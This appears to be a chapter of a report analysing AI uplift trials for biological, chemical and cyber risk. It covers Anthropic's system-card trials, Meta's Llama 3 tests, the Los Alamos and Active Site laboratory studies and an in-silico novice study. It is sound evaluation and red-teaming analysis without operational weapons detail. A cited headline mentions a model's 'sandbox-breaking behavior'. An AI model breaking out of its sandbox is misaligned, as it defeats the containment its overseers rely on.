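After OpenAI's two trials in 2024, the fullest public record of company trials comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic reports its trials in *system cards*, documents that it publishes with each major model to describe how it tested the model. In early 2025 its participants were contractors working alone. By the end of that year they were biologists with PhDs, and in 2026 Anthropic began to pair biologists with people skilled at using language models.

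### Contractors for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial had three groups of 8 to 10 people, contracted through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply skilled workers to AI companies. One group had only the internet, and the other two could also use one of the new models. Participants had up to two days to write their plans, which the consultancy Deloitte graded.

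The control group, which had only internet access, averaged 25 percent. The Sonnet 4 group averaged 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, about two and a half times the control group's score. Partly because of this trial, which had at most 30 participants, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for stricter protections, and it released the model with those protections.

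People who take work from firms like these probably use language models more than most, which may have raised the AI groups' scores.

### PhD biologists for the next three models

The next trials had a harder task and better-qualified participants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company shared only with selected partners, describes biologists with PhD-level training writing a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Anthropic excluded people with expertise in biological weapons or in defence against them. Participants had 16 hours and used a version of the model without safeguards, so refusals could not limit them as they had limited OpenAI's students.

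The graders, whom Anthropic does not name, used a rubric with 96 points. They also checked for 18 *critical failures*, mistakes that would each ruin the whole procedure. Anthropic had decided in advance that a result would be notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

| Model tested | Participants | With the model | Internet only | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
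| Opus 4 | Contractors | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | Up to 2 days |
| Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | 10 | 11 | 16 hours over 4 days |
| Opus 4.6 | PhD-level biologists | 10 | 6 (shared) | 16 hours over 3 days |
| Mythos Preview, protocol | PhD-level biologists | 12 | 6 (shared) | 16 hours over 3 days |
| Mythos Preview, scenario | PhD-level biologists | 10 | None described | Up to 16 hours |
| Mythos 5, scenario | Teams of three | 5 teams | None described | Not stated |
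| Mythos 5, chemistry | PhD chemists | 7 | 3 | Not stated |
| Mythos 5, crop disease | PhD biologist and AI expert | 6 pairs | None described | 16 hours |
| Mythos 5.1, crop disease | PhD biologist and AI expert | 5 pairs | None described | 16 hours |

No participant wrote a complete protocol. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, more than twice the limit Anthropic had set, though their protocols were significantly better than the control group's. The groups with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shared one control group of six people, so one unusually good or bad biologist in it would have shifted the measured benefit of both models.

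Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a participant, using extra tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, average scores ranged from 27 percent of the available points in the control group to 68 percent for the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of AI-only condition, and the results here suggest that the biologists added little to what the model could write by itself. The difference of 0.3 failures between the averages for twelve people and five runs is far too small to show that the biologists made the protocols worse.

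If the biologists added little, a beginner might have got a similar protocol by asking for one. But the five runs also depended on Anthropic's staff, who chose the tools and set up the task, and a beginner would not have had their help. A beginner would also have been less likely to notice the critical failures or to be able to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

### Did Opus 4.6 help less than Opus 4.5?

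In Anthropic's card, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures. Those using the newer Opus 4.6 did worse, averaging 6.6, while those using Mythos Preview averaged fewer than either group.

The rise from 5.6 to 6.6 could easily be due to chance. With ten people in each group, it amounts to ten extra mistakes in total, and two careless participants could have made all of them.

Anthropic's text doesn't give *standard deviations*, the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average, but we can calculate a minimum for the Opus 4.6 group. Its best protocol had only two critical failures, 4.6 below the group's average. In a group of ten, that score alone means the standard deviation was at least 1.6. Even if every protocol in the Opus 4.5 group had the same number of critical failures, the one-failure gap between the groups' averages would not be statistically significant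 at the usual 5 percent level.

The real spread was probably larger. If the standard deviation was 2 in both groups, chance would produce a gap of at least one failure, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.9 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 to 2.9 more. The results are therefore consistent with the newer model helping slightly more or a good deal less.

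The two groups also had different schedules. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. Anthropic warns that this may account for some of the differences in results, and an extra night's sleep might help someone spot a mistake. Because the groups consisted of different people, it would be fairer to compare each group's gain over its own control group, since weaker biologists should lower the scores of both the group and its control.

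The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than twice as large and both groups had three days. But Anthropic uses "significantly" only for the improvement over the internet-only group.

### Ten biologists and a panel of specialists

In the second Mythos Preview trial, ten PhD-level biologists, again without weapons or defence expertise, had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Several outside experts graded the plans and found none that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They judged the results consistent with those for earlier models.

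Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. The graders had to estimate the model's contribution from the finished plans. Although they could recognise a bad plan, they could not know what the same biologist would have written using a search engine instead.

More than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity also tried to develop scenarios with the model, as red-teamers rather than trial participants. Most produced a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. Anthropic contrasts their success with the biologists' failure and concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have. That may be right, but the specialists rated their own scenarios, while outside graders assessed the biologists' plans, so some of the difference could come from people rating their own work more generously.

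Several specialists reported that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. This possibility is a good reason not to rely on participants' opinions of how much a model helped them.

### What the cards for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 add

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model as both Fable 5, the public version with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. It did the same with versions 5.1 and 5.2. All three releases came with new exercises involving people, but only the first clearly included an internet-only control.

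Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists had the model and a control group of three had only the internet. All worked independently, and outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores for the two groups. With so few people, a simple rank-based test would reach significance only if the chemists with the model scored higher in at least 19 of the 21 possible pairings with the control group.

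For biology, Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. RAND had suggested almost the same mix for its red cells in 2023. Anthropic's teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Like RAND's crimson and black cells, the teams had no control group, so it is unclear how they would have done without AI.

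In the card, Anthropic calls the teams "non-expert teams", although each included a PhD biologist, and calls the chemists who had only the internet a "non-expert control group", although they had PhDs in chemistry. It presumably means that they weren't weapons specialists. They would count as experts under the definitions in most other trials, so someone comparing "non-experts" across studies could easily mistake them for beginners.

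Anthropic put most weight on a third exercise, in which six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this result as its strongest sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise.

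The result supports that reading only if specialists would have beaten generalists without AI. Nobody tried the task without the model, so the task may not have rewarded specialist knowledge. With only six pairs, the result could also be due to chance. If specialists and generalists had been equally good, generalist pairs would have taken the top two places one time in five.

The graders, who had seen only the finished work, guessed that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

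Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders couldn't reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist pair beat one specialist pair on every measure. A small change in order between two such small exercises is unsurprising. In both exercises, specialists had no large advantage on this task when everyone had the model.

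Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the tool. They had not tried, though, and after working with it for 16 hours they may have misjudged how they would have managed without it.

Anthropic also recruited its own STEM Fellows, scientists on an internal programme, who acted as red-teamers for the first time and tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Staff are convenient for secret work on an unreleased model, but they probably know how it behaves better than an outsider would.

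The exercise for version 5.2, in November 2026, was larger. The card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

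These results are again opinions and estimates, and the quoted passages mention no group that worked without AI. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold, but wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its mind. Without such a cutoff, which Anthropic had set for the virology trial, it is hard to know what adding participants would achieve.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers of the 5.2 model. Frontier Design had already worked with Anthropic on the crop exercises.

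### How written thresholds decide who takes part

AI companies publish safety policies with *thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections. A threshold usually describes the person the model might help, so it indicates whom a trial should recruit.

As Anthropic worded it in September 2026, the lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, concerns helping "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make known weapons. The natural participants are science graduates who have never worked with dangerous organisms. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit from a few world-leading specialists, which a trial with beginners could hardly test.

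Changes in how Anthropic defined the risk seem to have influenced its choice of participants. An earlier policy asked whether a model could raise people with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of a state weapons programme. Anthropic noted that this wording resembled what it measured for Mythos Preview, where PhD biologists worked alone. When the June 2026 card defined CB-2 by whether a model could replace a specialist, Anthropic added an exercise that compared generalists with specialists.

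Trial participants don't always match the people described in a threshold. Anthropic lists the virology protocol trial under known weapons, the subject of CB-1, but its participants had far more training than the undergraduates in that threshold. Such a trial can still be informative if the participants fail, because if PhD biologists can't write a working protocol with the model, people with less training probably can't either. If they had succeeded, Anthropic would still have needed a trial with less experienced people to learn whether the model could help them do the same.

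Anthropic is unlikely to run a trial with beginners soon for this purpose, because the result would no longer change its decision. It already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 abilities and applies the corresponding protections. This approach is cautious and saves money, but the public learns little from these cards about how much the newest models help beginners. Anthropic has separately supported laboratory work with beginners.

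Anthropic gives a similar reason for sometimes omitting trials. When a model doesn't advance the frontier, the company may skip slow and expensive tests that are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

OpenAI's thresholds also distinguish beginners from experts. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the "High" level covers meaningful help for novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", in creating known threats. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". A trial for the first would need people like the students in OpenAI's January 2024 study, and a trial for the second would need people at least as qualified as that study's biologists.

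Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 describes attackers by their resources, referring to uplift for "low to medium resourced actors". This gives recruiters less guidance than a description of scientific training would, because someone with little money can have anything from no scientific training to a doctorate. Two teams could therefore both follow the wording and choose quite different participants.

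None of these thresholds specifies how skilled the attacker is with AI. Anthropic's later trial designs add an expert AI user to each team because, in the company's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes both scientific knowledge and skill with language models. Its chemistry testers also found that the model performed better for people who knew more. A pair with both kinds of expertise therefore comes closer to showing the most a model can contribute, but it poorly represents a lone graduate who is new to chatbots.

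### What other companies disclose

OpenAI and Meta both published trials of biological risk with human participants in 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded seven AI companies on safety, including both of these, and found that only Anthropic had published such trials. The finding makes sense only if it is limited to the models then on sale.

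For the trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recruited low-skilled participants, who had no formal training, and moderately skilled ones, who had some training and practical experience in science or operations. They worked in teams of two and had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had a Llama 3 model with search tools and a library of scientific papers.

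Specialists scored the plans and discussed their scores, much as RAND's judges had. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either of the two model sizes, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. Meta wrote that it had checked that its sample was large enough, but its report of the results does not give the number of participants, so a reader can't tell whether the trial ruled out a moderate benefit or merely failed to detect one.

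OpenAI has also become more cautious. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it applied the protections for its High level, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As at Anthropic, this removes the main reason to run a trial with novices before release.

Google published less about Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model of late 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google often named a test and called it informative without giving the result. He found Anthropic's 150-page card far more detailed, but noted that it also left out results in this way in several places. In its August 2025 card for Grok 4, xAI relied on automated biology benchmarks and reported no uplift trial.

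Amazon's large trial of non-experts is the clearest exception to the move away from recruiting beginners. Gupta and colleagues stated a limit on participants' biology training, so readers can judge whom the results might apply to.

### Cyber trials

The other trial in the Llama 3 report was on hacking, and Meta recruited 62 volunteers for it from its own staff. It classed 31 as experts and 31 as novices, based on their experience in offensive security, the work of breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses. Everyone first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, and then a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family. Neither group showed significant uplift.

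Meta compared each person with themselves, which kept differences in ability between people from obscuring the result. But everyone used the model second. Practice on the first challenge may have improved the second score, tiredness may have lowered it, and the second challenge may have been slightly harder. Meta could have separated these effects from the model's effect by letting half the volunteers use it first and by swapping the two challenges.

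A Meta employee who counts as a "novice" because they have never attacked a computer system may still write software for a living, so the result applies better to technically able people who are new to hacking than to people with no background in computing. Aguirre and colleagues also reported the skill levels of their participants in the British hacking trial.

Anthropic's recent cyber evaluations mostly test the model by itself. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, without comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. Anthropic probably tests this way because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself by running commands, whereas a biological plan still needs someone to do the laboratory work. As models do more of the hacking alone, the user's skill may matter less, and a trial with people would miss an attack that needs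 hardly any human help.

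## What happened when beginners worked in a real laboratory?

Someone has to carry out a biological plan by hand, and much of that work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skills that people learn through practice and rarely write down. For example, an experienced biologist can often tell whether cells are healthy by looking at them. Written trials can't measure whether a chatbot makes up for a lack of these skills, so a few teams have tested beginners in a laboratory. Early pilots suggested that beginners might do better than many biologists expected. But in the largest trial, which had 153 participants and harder tasks, hardly anyone finished the main sequence, with or without AI.

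### The pilots

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot the company ran in 2024. Eight people followed laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well on every task, and Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. The company took the strong results as a hint that a lack of tacit knowledge may hold beginners back less than many people think. But it doesn't describe the participants' backgrounds, and it calls the procedures fairly basic. Because nearly everyone in the internet-only group succeeded, the pilot couldn't have revealed much uplift.

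Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, set a harder task in the pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein. The task took about three days, and each person could attempt it twice. Five people had only the internet, while the other five also had ChatGPT with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

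| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After the second attempts, the gap was one person.

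The second-attempt figures are also hard to interpret because specialists helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting another question to put to the AI. This let the researchers watch more people attempt the later stages, but it mixed the effect of ChatGPT with the effect of the specialists' help. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the task had been too easy for the control group, but said the help made even this uncertain. They suggest giving participants in future trials less time, or incomplete or mislabelled supplies.

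In early sessions, researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak. Most volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Text answers from o1 seemed to fix that problem, but some users said the answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

Employees of a national laboratory may be unusually comfortable with technical instructions, even if they have never done any biology. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that any study can recruit a truly representative group, and recommend recording as much as possible about each participant instead. But their results table identifies people only by number, so readers can't tell whether the three who used ChatGPT and finished on their first attempt were engineers or office staff.

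The UK AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute is now called, reported a more positive result in December 2025. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. But the institute gives no number of participants, no definition of a novice and no result for people without AI. Those novices might have succeeded anyway. Persistent people may also ask more questions and succeed more often, even if the answers don't help. (The institute's better-known figure, that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7, is about writing a feasible procedure, not carrying one out.)

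### Who joined the Active Site trial

After its pilot, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

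Active Site advertised at universities in the Boston area, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults who could attend all eight weeks and follow written safety instructions in English. They could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience growing mammalian cells, assembling DNA or measuring genetic material.

Of the 153 people who joined, 81 percent were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, 32 percent from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and 18 percent from the humanities or elsewhere. Their average age was about 23 or 24.

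On a questionnaire that scored laboratory experience from 0 to 30, 84 percent of participants scored 10 or less. Many had some practice with pipettes, which measure tiny amounts of liquid, but hardly anyone had done the kind of work needed for the virus production task.

The random draw put 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the internet-only control arm. The arms were similar in age, sex and laboratory experience. Fifteen people in the AI arm had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven in the control arm. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, and if it mattered at all, it probably favoured the AI arm.

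### What the participants had to do

After a warm-up with pipettes, participants had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own (virus production). These tasks represent the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In a fifth task, participants measured the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample. Active Site chose unrelated, low-risk materials for the tasks so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

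Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure. Staff gave them safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or how to use the equipment. They chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They worked alone, could try each task as often as they liked, and could work on several at once.

All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before they were randomly assigned to an arm. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Both arms could read online forums but not post questions, and Active Site blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a biologist for help. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or 156 hours in total.

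### How many succeeded

The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm did so, and five in the control arm.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
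| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-value of 0.759 is high because the test counted only differences in AI's favour, and the AI arm did slightly worse. The interval is more useful, and runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Only nine people completed the sequence, and two more successes in the AI arm would have put that arm ahead. The trial therefore had little power to detect a moderate benefit, although the result is hard to reconcile with a very large one.

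Cell culture gave the best evidence that AI helped, partly because enough people succeeded for a difference between the arms to show. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher in the AI arm, with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1 points. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because excluding people after randomisation can make the arms less comparable. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI arm and 62.5 percent of the control arm succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). This was the only task where excluding people materially changed the result. Almost equal numbers dropped out of each arm, so the difference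 is probably not an artefact of who left. The p-value is below the usual threshold, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so part of the AI arm's lead in virus production came from having more people who could attempt it. Of those who succeeded at cell culture, about 26 percent with AI and 21 percent without it went on to produce the virus, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

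### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

A pass-or-fail count treats someone who failed at the last step like someone who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and found that a larger share of the AI arm reached 21 of them. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.)

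The results from the 22 steps are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. Anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had already passed the first three, and the same people worked on all the tasks, so a few unusually capable people in one arm could have put it ahead at most steps. Hong and colleagues partly accounted for this by analysing how far each person got in each task. They estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

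They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent *credible interval* of 0.74 to 2.62. This means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all.

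The model's estimate for completing the whole sequence is separate from the 1.4. It is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1 even though fewer people completed the sequence with AI than without it, because the model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related. The better results in cell culture and virus production therefore raise the estimate for the whole sequence.

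The chat logs give some reason to doubt that assumption. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but were about as likely to request the right ones. If AI helps people with one kind of task and misleads them on another, its average effect across tasks is a poor guide to how much it would help with a project that requires both.

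### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecasts were that 12 percent of the control arm and 27 percent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for the AI arm.

The 17 virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Thirty "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, gave medians of 8 and 16 percent. The 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started, although with so few of them, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Either way, a specialist's opinion of what a beginner could do with a chatbot is weak evidence, and much of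 the earlier debate relied on such opinions.

### What the participant data show

Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some kinds of participant more than others. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Neither prior biology experience (p = 0.27) nor prior experience with language models (p = 0.12) detectably changed AI's effect.

The estimates weakly suggest that AI helped less for people who already knew more biology or had used AI more, but the intervals also allow for no difference or a small one in the other direction. The trial was poorly suited to testing the effect of biology experience because its entry rules excluded anyone who had much of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices. The Active Site data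 don't support this, but they can't rule it out.

General reasoning ability predicted success. Each increase of one standard deviation on a nonverbal reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 1.24 to 2.94), and the pattern was similar in both arms. The choice of participants therefore probably affected how many people succeeded, although it had no detectable effect on how much AI helped.

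People in the AI arm sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Some generated almost no text with them, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million *tokens*, the word fragments developers use to measure text. Heavier use did not predict success at cell culture (p = 0.34), unlike in the British studies.

Neither finding shows what would happen if a given person used AI more, because participants chose how much to use it. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask AI for help, which could hide a real benefit. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to different amounts of AI use, or of training in it, could separate the effect of AI from the tendency of struggling participants to use it more.

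Forty percent of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong in an experiment. The true share may be lower, because the count covers OpenAI's and Google's models but not Claude, which generated about a quarter of the text. Uploading more images did not predict success.

Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as a helpful source, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. The control arm apparently overestimated how useful a chatbot would have been.

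Four people in the control arm admitted using AI to help them study. Leaving them out of the analysis changed none of the conclusions. Another seven gave no answer, so the true number could be higher.

### Do these volunteers resemble the novice they stand for?

The volunteers' training is a fair match for that of the imagined attacker, who has no laboratory skills and tries to learn them from a chatbot, with no expert to ask. Only 22 of the 153 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree in any subject, so most had slightly less education than the science graduates in Anthropic's lower threshold, but many were partway through a relevant course.

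The 127 participants who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population, so the typical participant scored higher than roughly five in six people. Since reasoning scores predicted success, a group closer to average would probably have done worse in both arms. Attackers may not be average either, and nobody has a good sample of them for comparison.

The volunteers' motivation is harder to judge. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and 84 percent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, a high rate for eight weeks of frustrating work. But an attacker could also study in the evenings and continue for a year, so the final success rates probably understate what determined beginners could do.

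In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a beginner outside the trial would have to obtain. It also simplified the cloning task and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project by themselves.

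These differences affect both arms, so they matter less for the comparison than for the success rates, but they could still change the uplift. A chatbot might be more useful for planning a project and choosing equipment than for handling cells, in which case the trial left out some of the work where AI helps most. More time could also favour either arm, because the AI arm might learn to use the models better or the control arm might catch up, as it partly did on the second attempt at Los Alamos.

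Skill with AI is probably the biggest mismatch. Writing for METR, Righetti (2026) points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A four-hour course doesn't provide that skill or those tools. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their estimate as a worst case.

But some of the errors in molecular cloning came from the models themselves, so better prompting might not have produced the missing uplift.

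### Laboratory trials after the summer of 2025

The trial tested models that are now well out of date. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. All later Anthropic models, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.2, came out after the trial ended.

After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change soon. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. They had badly overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial, so their new forecasts also deserve some caution.

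Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models improve, and thinks it could extend the method to other groups, such as PhD students. The laboratory studies in Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of uplift studies included Anthropic's pilot, the Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial. The September 2026 review also cited the Active Site trial as evidence on laboratory work.

At least one AI company has begun new laboratory trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes them as early-stage and intended for more capable models than Beam. In the trial that Reflection had finished by then, novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. They had help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model, so the trial compared two AI systems.

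## Can beginners with AI match experts on written and computer tasks?

In the laboratory trial, AI made no measurable difference to how many beginners completed the core tasks. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of written and computer tasks that came out the same month, found that beginners with AI did far better than beginners without it and outscored experts on three of four tests. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The evidence that AI helped beginners on these tasks is good. The evidence that they outperformed experts is weaker, because the experts had less time on most of these tests and at least two of the beginners' leads were small.

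### Two groups and eight sets of tasks

Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten people, mostly from fields outside science and technology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and Python programming experience, did longer computer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single task.

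| Test set | Who took it | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | The ten | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | The ten | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | The ten | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | The ten | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | The ten | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The ten | 18 | 4 hours |
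| ABC-Bench | The 47 | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | The 47 | 1, in six parts | 13 hours |

Participants with AI access could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers. Every 30 minutes, all participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

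The ten participants knew which condition was coming next because the conditions alternated. Anything they learned from a chatbot on one question could help them on the next one without it, which would make AI look less useful than it was. But someone who knows the chatbot will be back for the next question may give up sooner without it, which would have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the ten had little reason to cheat, since they were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for right answers. The same pay arrangement also gave them little reason to persevere with a hard question when they had only a search engine.

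### What the participants scored

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, at just over 17 percent compared with about 5 percent after statistical adjustment. The paper says they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but it labels the interval as an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they rose from about 1 to 19 to about 1 to 5, or roughly fourfold. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval would be a substantial effect.

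| Test | Novices with AI | Compared with | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices, internet only | 5.1% |
| | | Experts without AI | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices, internet only | 10.4% |
| | | Experts without AI | 31.0% |
| | | Models alone, on average | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts without AI | 32.5% |
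| | | Model alone | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Model alone | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Models alone, on average | 10.7% |
| | | Best model alone | 21.1% |
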